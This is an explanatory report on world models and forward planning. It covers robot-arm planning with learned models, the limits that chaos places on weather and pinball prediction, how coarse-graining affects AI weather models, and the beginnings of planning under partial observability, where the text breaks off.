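# Limits of forward planning and world models in partially observed physical environments

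## What is a world model, and how does an agent plan with one?

A world model predicts how an environment will change under given actions. It can be learned from data or built by hand. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can use one to simulate possible actions before choosing which to take, which is called forward planning. Robotics groups use world models to control arms and vehicles, and AI companies build them to generate video that a user can steer. Part of the interest in world models comes from the hope that a machine able to simulate the physical world well enough could work out what to do in almost any situation.

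In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of external reality and uses it to test possible actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, credits Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture with bringing this idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Dyna combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. *World Models* (2026), by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, dates the idea's revival to 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that neural networks could learn a compact model of an environment and that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by that model. Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machines then made a world model central to the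 design, using it to fill in what the senses miss about the present and to predict where an imagined sequence of actions would lead. Investment has followed, with disclosed funding for "physical AI" reaching $7.38 billion in the first seven months of 2026, compared with $3.77 billion in all of 2025, according to CB Insights figures cited in *世界模型* (2026), by the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily).

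### A robot arm, a box and a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a cup from behind a box on a table. The *state* of the scene at any moment is everything about it that matters to the task, including the position and speed of each object, the weight of the cup, and whether there is coffee inside. The arm's controller receives only an *observation*, such as one camera image and the readings from the arm's joints. While the box is in the way, the image may not show the cup at all. This lack of access to the full state is called *partial observability*.

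An *action* is a command for the next moment, such as "move the hand five centimetres left and open the gripper". A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. A policy need not involve planning, so a reflex counts as one.

A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a conditional probability, $s' \sim p(s' \mid s, a)$, since the same push on the same box can end in more than one way. The model can then use its prediction as the starting state for the next one. A sequence of future states produced this way is a *rollout*, and the number of steps the planner looks ahead when it compares actions is its *planning horizon*.

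### One planning cycle

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes a planner for a real tabletop arm that is similar enough to the example that we can follow its steps. Its world model learned from less than 62 hours of video of such an arm and a record of how the hand moved. The training data did not indicate which task a clip showed or whether the attempt had succeeded.

The cycle starts with an observation, which consists of a 256-by-256-pixel camera image and seven numbers for the hand's position, its orientation and the opening of the gripper. An encoder network then estimates the state by turning the image into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. This grid, with the hand's pose, represents the state of the table. A grid computed from one frame can hold little about an object that the frame does not show, so the agent would need memory or a guess to account for the cup behind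 the box. Errors in the state estimate carry over into prediction and planning. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a robot whose internal state loses track of an obstacle it can't currently see. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may have too little time to stop once the obstacle comes into view.

Next the planner proposes action sequences. It draws 800 candidates at random, each coordinate from a bell curve, and the world model rolls every candidate forward to a predicted grid of numbers. The encoder has already turned a photograph of the goal (the cup in the gripper, for instance) into a grid of the same kind. A candidate's score is the distance between the two:

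$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

Here $P$ is the world model, $s$ the hand's pose, $z$ the encoded current image, $T$ the planning horizon, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. Lower scores are better. The planner keeps the best-scoring candidates, shifts and narrows the bell curves to fit them, and draws new candidates. After ten rounds it returns the centre of the final curves. This procedure is the cross-entropy method, which most of the planners below use.

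Finally, the arm executes only the first action of the chosen sequence. The camera then takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

The system worked on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 80%. Meta compared it with Octo, a 2024 vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a policy network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Octo received a goal image instead of the verbal instruction and succeeded in 15% of trials on each task. Each figure averages only ten trials per laboratory, so chance may well explain why the system did better on the longer task than on the grasp it includes.

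In the trials for which *V-JEPA 2* reports planning times, the planner planned only one action ahead, and each action could move the hand no more than about 13 centimetres. For the pick-and-place task, the experimenters supplied three photographs in order, showing the cup in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner used the first as its goal for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. The first two photographs are *subgoals*, targets that split a long task into shorter ones. People did the long-range part of the planning by choosing these subgoals.

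To reach a cup behind the box, the arm must first go up or sideways, and that move may make the scene look less like the goal photograph. A planner that scores only one step ahead would tend to push the hand straight towards the box. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges more generally that tasks where the greedy move is wrong, including pick-and-place without the intermediate photographs, need planning over a long horizon.

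### Looking again

The arm could also compute one long plan at the start and carry it out without checking the camera again, which is called *open-loop* execution. If the gripper brushes the box in the second movement and shifts it by a centimetre, every later movement starts from a different situation than the one the arm planned for. *Closed-loop* control adjusts the actions to new observations.

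In *model predictive control* (MPC), the closed-loop method in the cycle above, the agent plans a short way ahead, executes the first action or actions, observes, and plans again. Researchers differ on how much of the plan to execute before observing again. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) executes one action per plan. In *DexLatentWorld* (2026), which covers robot hands and grippers, the robot executes the first part of each plan. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), the agent executes the whole optimised sequence before replanning, so it is open loop within each sequence and closed loop between sequences.

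Frequent replanning takes computing time. V-JEPA 2's planner needed 16 seconds per action. The same test with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many candidates, which comes to more than an hour for one pick-and-place. The advantage of MPC is that it tolerates prediction errors. The predictions only have to be good enough to pick the next move, because the planner discards the rest of the rollout when a new image arrives. But replanning does not replace foresight, since an arm that has wedged itself between the box and a wall has to replan from that position.

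### Three uses

Planning at the moment of decision is only one way to use a world model. Wang and colleagues separate it from two others.

A model can supply imagined experience for training a policy. The controller practises the fetch in thousands of rollouts, and the training procedure adjusts the policy according to the results. Afterwards the robot may act without querying the model again, which makes it fast. However, the policy can retain the model's errors, and there is no longer a prediction to inspect.

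Researchers can also use a world model to test policies. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, cites WorldEval, which ranks robot policies, including successive saved versions of one policy, without running them on a real robot. Wang and colleagues say that such evidence requires the evaluating model to be sufficiently independent of the system under test, and its simulated conditions to cover those the robot will meet. A high score shows little if the policy was trained in the same model.

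### Three kinds of model

Researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six research objects that go by the name. A much-cited scheme by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li sorts world models by their output: pixels (renderers), physical states (simulators) or actions (planners). For a robot arm working at a table, what the model is made of matters more than what it outputs.

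In a *hand-built simulator*, engineers write down the geometry of the scene and the equations of motion. Someone must also supply physical quantities, such as the mass of a cup or the friction of a table. Wang and colleagues note that the assumptions in such a simulator can be explicit, whereas a learned simulator depends on its training data, which may not generalise.

A *video generator* predicts future images. It can learn from internet video, so it covers far more of the world than any engineer could describe by hand. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, for example, generates scenes that a user can move through and alter by typing. The Indian Express, in *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*, dates its announcement to 27 October 2026 and reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor. DeepMind lists shifting or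 drifting details and objects among its limitations as a simulation continues. Convincing images also don't guarantee correct physics. In Meta's test, the Cosmos planner brought the hand to its target in 80% of trials but never grasped the cup. This is limited evidence about video generators in general, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from and, as far as Meta's researchers knew, nobody had reported using it for robot control before.

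A *latent model* predicts in a compressed representation, such as V-JEPA 2's grid of numbers, rather than in pixels. Rollouts take little compute, so the planner can compare many more of them, and the model uses no capacity on the grain of the table top. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that compression can throw away a detail that turns out to be critical, and that people find it harder to check a prediction they can't look at. Some designs combine latent prediction with video. PAN 2, which Xing's institute in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs video from it. This lets users compare the predictions with what really happens, as WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains.

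### The hypothesis

Xing and colleagues open their essay by asking what one would do with a perfect simulation of every possible future, and they take their picture of it from the novel *Dune*, whose prophesied hero simulates the outcome of all possible plans and picks the best. Their formal version is a decision rule. In slightly simplified notation, the agent chooses the action sequence

$$a^{*}_{t:T-1} = \arg\max_{a_{t:T-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma_k\, r(g, s_k) + \gamma_T V(s_T)\right]$$

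where $r(g, s_k)$ is the reward for progress towards goal $g$ in state $s_k$, the weights $\gamma$ discount later rewards, $V$ estimates everything that comes after the last simulated step, and the expectation runs over the world model's rollouts.

DeepMind emphasizes using world models to train agents more than using them to search for plans. It calls the ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments a key stepping stone to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk on the previous version, describes training agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated worlds. Calling this ability a stepping stone is a modest claim, and DeepMind is describing its own product.

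This report examines a stronger hypothesis than either, that a good enough simulator plus enough search yields open-ended apparent intelligence in the physical world. A simulator is "good enough" if it predicts the consequences of actions accurately enough to rank plans correctly. "Search" means comparing candidate action sequences by their rollouts. A system is "open-ended" if it can keep producing new and useful behaviour beyond a fixed list of tasks. "Apparent intelligence" is behaviour that an observer would call intelligent, whatever mechanism produces it. This definition leaves open whether a planner understands anything.

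The hypothesis is nearly a tautology in its ideal form. If the agent has the true state, a model identical to the world and time to try every sequence, no other sequence can beat the one it chooses, because the formula selects the sequence with the best expected result. Even then, a plan with branches, such as "look round the box, then reach left or right", can beat every fixed sequence. The hypothesis therefore has content only as a claim that imperfect systems still behave well. Xing and colleagues observe that agents rarely have the true state outside simple settings such as chess and Go. The formula also takes the goal $g$ as given, just as Meta's arm was given its photographs, and an open-ended system would need a source of new goals.

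Four obstacles limit how far ahead an agent can plan. Chaos limits prediction even with exact equations, because in many physical systems tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, at a rate measured by the Lyapunov exponent. Hidden state forces the agent to plan from a belief state, a probability distribution over the situations that fit what it has observed and done so far. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so ten options per step give $10^{20}$ possible twenty-step plans. A learned model also makes small errors at every step, which compound as it feeds its own predictions back in. *V-JEPA 2* lists both the growth of the search space and the accumulation of error among the limits of its own planner, which looked one action ahead.

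## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

A forecaster never knows the starting state of a chaotic system exactly, so even exact equations give a forecast that is useful for only a limited time. That time depends on how large the initial error in the state is and how fast it grows.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose two copies of a system start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart. If the system is chaotic, the distance between them grows on average as

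$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The rate $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. A system has as many exponents as it has variables, but the largest soon dominates because a random error nearly always has some component in the fastest-growing direction.

Now let one copy be the real world and the other the forecast, and let $\Delta$ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting $\delta(T) = \Delta$ and taking logarithms gives the time the forecast lasts:

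$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If $\Delta$ is the error of guessing the long-run average, $T$ is the *prediction horizon*, the time after which the forecast is no better than that guess.

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it only slowly. If errors double every day and a forecaster can tolerate an error a thousand times the initial one, the forecast lasts about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise extend it to twenty days, and instruments a million times more precise extend it to thirty. The horizon is inversely proportional to the exponent, so halving the growth rate would double the horizon. A forecaster can't slow the atmosphere down but can sometimes model only the slower part of it, which matters a great deal for AI weather models.

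The classic example of chaos comes from *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reduced a convecting fluid to three equations and found that all of their solutions were unstable. His equations also show that $\lambda$ is only an average. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) traces a small ring of possible starting states through them. When the ring starts in one region, it keeps its size, so the forecast stays good. When it starts in another, it spreads until the forecaster can't tell which half of the system's range the true state will end up in.

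### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a case simple enough to calculate by hand. Three disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm, stand in a triangle near the top of a pinball table, with gaps $L$ of 5 cm between them. The player wants the ball to keep bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance $b$. It strikes the surface at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R \sin\theta$. A second ball, travelling parallel to the first but a tiny distance $db_0$ to one side, strikes at a slightly different angle, and the difference is $d\theta = db_0 / (R\cos\theta)$. A bounce turns the ball by an amount that depends on twice the angle of impact, so the two paths leave the disk $2\,d\theta$ apart in direction. By the time they have crossed the gap to the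 next disk, the distance between them is at least

$$db_1 \;\geq\; 2L\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 \;=\; 5\,db_0$$

The error therefore grows at least fivefold per bounce, and after $N$ bounces it has grown by a factor of at least $5^N$. An initial error of $10^{-10}$ metres, about the diameter of an atom, reaches at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk dead centre, the other may miss it.

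In the terms of the horizon formula, $\lambda$ is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 per bounce. Setting the tolerated error at 2 cm gives these horizons:

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| $10^{-10}$ metres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| $10^{-13}$ metres | 16.2 |

Going from the third row to the fourth means measuring a thousand times better, and it buys about four more bounces.

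Heninger's calculation assumes a flat, frictionless board, perfectly circular disks that return all of the ball's energy, and a player who knows the ball's starting velocity exactly. These assumptions make the idealised game easier to predict than a real one. The calculation also treats the ball as a point, which makes the game harder to predict. A ball with some width behaves like a point bouncing between larger disks with narrower gaps, so the prediction error would grow more slowly per bounce, though still exponentially.

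Heninger justifies the atom-sized starting error partly by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which is not quite right for an object this heavy. For a pinball of around 80 grams, the principle alone would permit a starting error as small as roughly $10^{-17}$ metres. A better reason for stopping near the atomic scale is that the ball and the disks consist of atoms in constant thermal motion. The choice of reason hardly affects the conclusion, because even an error of $10^{-17}$ metres, growing fivefold per bounce, reaches 2 cm in about 22 bounces. Describing the ball by quantum mechanics doesn't make it predictable for longer either, since its wave packet spreads at the same Lyapunov rate.

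### When smaller errors grow faster

In pinball, a forecaster could always predict a few more bounces by measuring more precisely. Lorenz argued in 1969 that in some systems, better measurement can't extend the forecast beyond a fixed limit. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from cyclones a thousand kilometres across down to eddies inside a single cloud, and errors in the small motions grow faster than errors in the large ones. Lorenz estimated that errors in a cyclone's position and strength double in about three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside them faster still. Small errors quickly reach their maximum size and then disturb the next larger motions, and so on up to the cyclone. This is what Lorenz had in mind when he asked, in a 1972 talk, whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Palmer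 calls it the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the simpler chaos of the 1963 equations, where a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length.

Palmer illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes removes the errors at the old smallest scale and leaves errors at a new, smaller one. If errors at the new scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter. Even after infinitely many halvings the forecast lasts

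$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

The factor of two is only an illustration. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains how whether the real series has a finite sum depends on the way the flow's energy is spread across scales. Let $k$ be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and $E(k)$ the kinetic energy at that scale. Dimensional analysis gives each scale a characteristic time, $\tau(k) = k^{-3/2} E(k)^{-1/2}$. The argument rests on the assumption that an error takes about this long to spread to eddies twice the size. If the energy falls off as $k^{-p}$, then $\tau$ is proportional to $k^{(p-3)/2}$, and every halving of eddy size multiplies the time by $2^{(p-3)/2}$. If $p$ is below 3, this multiplier is less than one, so the series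 converges. Lorenz used $p = 5/3$, for which the multiplier is about 0.63 and the series sums to about 2.7 times its first term. At $p = 3$ every scale takes equally long, and the horizon grows without limit as the initial error shrinks.

If the series converges, the prediction horizon has a finite limit, however small the measurement error, unless that error is exactly zero. Lorenz wrote in his 1969 abstract that this limit "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

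This remains a theory about models of the atmosphere. As of Palmer (2024), nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, have this property. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's own model was that it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a 5/3 energy spectrum. Researchers also disagree about how much tiny disturbances matter in practice. In ensemble simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that forecasts of medium-sized weather often fail because of small errors at large scales. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further and argues, from equations for an idealised two-dimensional fluid, that interactions among many scales can make the large-scale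 motion more predictable.

### The two-week weather limit

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that theory guarantees the eventual decay of predictability but doesn't establish how fast it decays, and that the first estimates of the rate came from running very simple models. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. An early model of the global atmosphere had given an error-doubling time of five days, and extrapolation suggested a limit of about two weeks. At this rate errors grow only about sevenfold in two weeks, so the original estimate reflected the large observational errors of its time as well as the physics.

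*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives a much more detailed estimate. It distinguishes practical predictability, what forecasters can achieve with real instruments and models, from intrinsic predictability, what they could achieve with nearly perfect ones. Forecasters commonly measure skill with the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departures from normal conditions with the actual ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.6 is the usual threshold for a useful forecast. By this measure, the ECMWF's forecasts were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 three decades earlier.

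To estimate the intrinsic limit, Zhang and colleagues ran ECMWF's 9-kilometre model for 20 days from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they ran ten forecasts whose starting states differed by realistic measurement errors, and ten more with those differences cut to a tenth. They measured how long the forecasts took to differ from one another as much as the weather on randomly chosen days does. Cutting the initial differences to a tenth extended forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days, but helped much less with small phenomena such as thunderstorms.

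One of the runs shows what happens at the limit of prediction. ECMWF's model, started 15 days ahead, failed to predict a severe cold spell in northern Europe in early January 2016. A second run, whose starting state differed from the first by a tenth the size of current measurement errors, predicted slightly mild weather in Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures actually stayed near normal or slightly above.

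If a tenfold reduction in error extends the forecast horizon by five days, the horizon formula implies that errors double about every day and a half. Under the formula, another tenfold reduction would add another five days, but it would add less if Lorenz's 1969 argument is right.

The same model produced both the "real" weather in the experiment and the forecasts of it. The experiment therefore measures how fast the model's own trajectories separate, and it is only as reliable as the model. Other simulations of this kind give somewhat longer limits. Vonich and Hakim cite about 17 days for the middle latitudes, more than 20 for the tropics, and about 23 for forecasts that average over an ensemble of runs.

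### A month of skill, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim studied the limit by asking whether any starting state would have produced a good forecast a month ahead, rather than how fast two forecasts separate.

They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that takes two global weather states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Longer forecasts are rollouts of these six-hour steps. Because GraphCast is a neural network, software can calculate how a change in each number of the starting state would affect the final error. Vonich and Hakim began with the recorded state from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and compared the forecast with what the weather went on to do. They then adjusted the starting state $\mathbf{x}$ to reduce the error $\mathcal{L}$, and repeated this many times:

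$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{old}})$$

where the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ collects the calculated effects of all the numbers in the starting state, and $\eta$ controls the size of each adjustment. They first fitted two days of weather, then five, then eight, and so on, since fitting a long stretch all at once tends to get stuck.

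They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. At ten days, the optimised forecasts had 86% less squared error on average than forecasts from the unadjusted states, so the typical size of the error fell by about 63%. The reduction in squared error was never below 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted up to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, and a smaller but statistically significant advantage over the unadjusted forecasts lasted until day 33.

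This result shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for almost four weeks from some starting states that differ from the recorded ones by about as much as ordinary measurement error. It doesn't show that anyone could have found such a state when the forecast was made, because the procedure needs the following weeks of weather as input. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such states in real time remains an open question.

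Predicting the weather more than 14 days ahead would probably be very hard, because beyond that point the necessary adjustments became so fine that they required 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. A 32-bit number already carries about seven significant digits, far more than any weather instrument can supply.

It is also unclear whether the adjusted states are closer to the truth. Because GraphCast is itself chaotic, an optimiser that can adjust roughly ten million numbers in the starting state may be able to steer the forecast towards a known outcome by compensating for GraphCast's own errors. To check this, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather, a neural weather model with a different design, from the optimised states. If the adjustments had corrected real errors in the recorded weather, they should improve any good model's forecasts. The benefit to Pangu-Weather was greatest at four days,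 when its squared error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

About a third of the improvement carried over to Pangu-Weather. The real share may be larger, because Pangu-Weather could use only one of the two adjusted weather states and doesn't accept some of the adjusted variables. An earlier study by the same researchers, of a single heatwave in 2021, found comparable benefits in both models.

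Vonich and Hakim offer some evidence that the adjustments do more than exploit quirks of the network. On average, the adjustments strengthen the Hadley circulation, the large overturning flow in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon measurements independently suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of this flow. But adding the average adjustment alone reduced forecast error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each starting time, and their physical explanation is much less certain.

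### Better forecasts from less detail

AI weather models are chaotic, but they seem to lack the butterfly effect. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig divided a realistic initial error by a thousand. The remaining error grew very quickly at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

Later work has extended the test to models that generate a range of possible forecasts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and reported that they do not reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors well. The evidence is thinner than that finding suggests, partly because it comes from one starting date in June 2021. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, the differences between forecasts in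 three of the four models were already as large as they could get at the start, so no early growth could be observed. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, began with small differences and did not amplify them, but that scale is close to the finest it can represent.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, propose an explanation that also accounts for why AI models forecast so well. Modern networks need only about 40 years of data, although researchers once thought that forecasting from past data alone was hopeless. One estimate, based on searching the records for a close match to today's weather, put the requirement at $10^{30}$ years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute much of the networks' success to *coarse-graining*, which means leaving small scales, fast changes or some variables out of a description of a system.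 The training data record the atmosphere on a grid of tens of kilometres and often at intervals of 6 to 24 hours, so they leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow most quickly. A network can still learn the average effect of these motions on the large-scale weather.

They tested this on the Lorenz 96 system, a standard toy model of the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables $X_i$, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$, with 32 attached to each slow one. With the parameter values they chose, the equations are

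$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = X_{i-1}(X_{i+1} - X_{i-2}) - X_i + 20 - \sum_{j=1}^{32} Y_{i,j}$$

$$\frac{dY_{i,j}}{dt} = -100\,Y_{i,j+1}(Y_{i,j+2} - Y_{i,j-1}) - 10\,Y_{i,j} + X_i$$

The last term in each equation links the two scales. Researchers can record everything in a toy system, which they can't do for the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained some networks on only the slow variables and others of the same design on all 264 variables. They also varied the interval between training snapshots from one step of the numerical solver to ten.

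The networks given only the slow variables, at the longest interval, behaved like AI weather models. They forecast the slow variables well and showed no butterfly effect. The networks given all the variables reproduced a rapid, butterfly-like growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

The researchers also measured the Lyapunov exponent for errors in the slow variables. One unit of time in this system corresponds to about five days of weather. In the true equations the exponent was 21.9 per unit, so tiny errors grew by a factor of $e$ in about five and a half hours. The network with complete data came close, at 26.8. The network with only slow variables and the longest interval had an exponent of 2.8, so errors took almost two days to grow that much. In the horizon formula, reducing $\lambda$ eightfold lengthens $T$ eightfold, which no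 plausible improvement in measurement could match. These exponents describe tiny errors, though. In the true system, the fast variables soon reach their maximum error and growth then slows, so the practical difference is smaller.

The exponents are better evidence than the drop in forecast accuracy, because some of that drop may come from the difficulty of learning 264 variables instead of 8, rather than from the butterfly effect. At the shortest interval, the network with complete data made an average error of 0.038 on the slow variables in a single step, before any error had time to grow. That was almost seven times the error of the network given only the slow variables, which was 0.0056.

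A similar doubt applies to the test on real weather. Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. Users normally combine them to reach a given time in as few steps as possible, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one alone. As the time step shrank from 24 hours to 1, small errors grew faster, and their growth became more like that in a physics-based model. The period over which forecasts had useful skill fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

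This is what the coarse-graining explanation predicts. But the one-hour network has to make 48 predictions to reach day two, while the 24-hour network needs only nine to reach day nine, and each prediction adds error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the one-hour network generates more small-scale variation than real weather contains and becomes unstable near the poles. They don't claim that it shows the real butterfly effect, and they say that separating these faults from learned physics needs further study.

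Networks trained to run the weather backwards provide more support. One trained on ERA5 could reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, while a matching network forecast 9.1 days into the future. Such reconstruction should be nearly impossible for a system with friction and mixing. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, for example, errors grow 16 times faster backwards in time than forwards. Networks could also run the Lorenz 96 system backwards when they were given only the slow variables, but not when they were given every variable. The coarse data evidently describe a smoother system than the real one, with much of its irreversibility removed.

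Vonich and Hakim used a strongly coarse-grained version of GraphCast, with a grid of one degree (about 110 kilometres at the equator) and a time step of six hours. In their tests, it lacked the burst of early error growth that physics-based models show. Good month-long forecasts should therefore be easier to find in GraphCast than in the atmosphere, so finding them in GraphCast is by itself weak evidence about the butterfly effect.

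Vonich and Hakim reasonably reply that the forecasts matched the real weather rather than another GraphCast run. They infer that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, which would explain why AI models lack the butterfly effect.

The inference depends on whether the adjustments to the starting states correspond to real conditions on the first day. If Lorenz was right, motions too small for a one-degree grid to record will have altered the large-scale weather by the third week. The historical record includes those alterations, so an optimiser fitted to the record can adjust the starting state to reproduce them, even if the adjustment matches nothing that was happening on the first day. The weak transfer to Pangu-Weather is what one would expect if a good part of the improvement were of this kind.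 Running the optimised states in a high-resolution physics-based model, which Vonich and Hakim suggest as future work, would help to settle this. Until someone does that, or makes a four-week forecast without knowing the outcome, the two-week limit is open to question but still the better guide to what a forecaster can do.

The coarse-graining result is better supported. A model that leaves out the fastest motions can predict large-scale weather several days ahead better than a similar model trained to follow them, so including more in a simulator does not always improve it.

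### What stays predictable

Beyond the prediction horizon, a forecaster can't predict which state the system will be in but can still estimate how often each kind of state occurs. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, this is possible because neighbouring trajectories separate but all settle into the same bounded region and visit its parts with the same long-run frequencies. Similarly, a pinball player who can't predict where the ball will be after twenty bounces could still estimate, from many trials, how often it escapes through each gap.

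Large, persistent patterns also remain predictable after the details no longer are. The two 15-day forecasts for January 2016 disagreed about temperatures across Europe and the United States, but both had the low-pressure centres that normally sit over the North Atlantic and North Pacific in winter. Climate projection relies on this kind of regularity. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that climate projection aims to estimate how the statistics of the Earth system change under new conditions, such as higher greenhouse gas levels, not to predict the weather on a particular day decades ahead.

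A model's statistical predictions can also be wrong, because it may learn the usual frequencies from past data and then misjudge how they shift when conditions change. Beucler and colleagues note that AI weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes absent from the AI models' training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that coarse-graining may be part of the cause, and they expect it to do the most harm in long climate simulations, where the discarded physics matters more.

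Even when a single forecast is unreliable, forecasters can predict more than the long-run average. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is currently predictable. If they spread out, the share that contains a storm gives an estimate of the storm's probability. Disaster-relief agencies once waited for an extreme event before sending supplies, because single forecasts were too unreliable. Palmer reports that they now set a probability threshold in advance by weighing costs against benefits, and send food, medicine and shelter when the forecast passes it.

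## What does it cost to plan without seeing the whole state?

Like a weather centre, a robot arm that can't see behind a box has observations that fit many possible states. The weather centre can only simulate how those states develop, but the arm can also look behind the box, nudge it or lift it, and what it finds should affect what it does next. Its plan has to allow for each thing it might find, which takes far more computation than planning from a known state.

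### Updating a belief

The standard model of this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from six parts:

- a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of observations $\Omega$
- $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
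- $R(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$
- $O(s', a, o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$

The planner knows all six, so its model of the world is perfect. The only thing it lacks is the current state, for which it substitutes a belief state $b$ that gives each state a probability. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

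$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the rest, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

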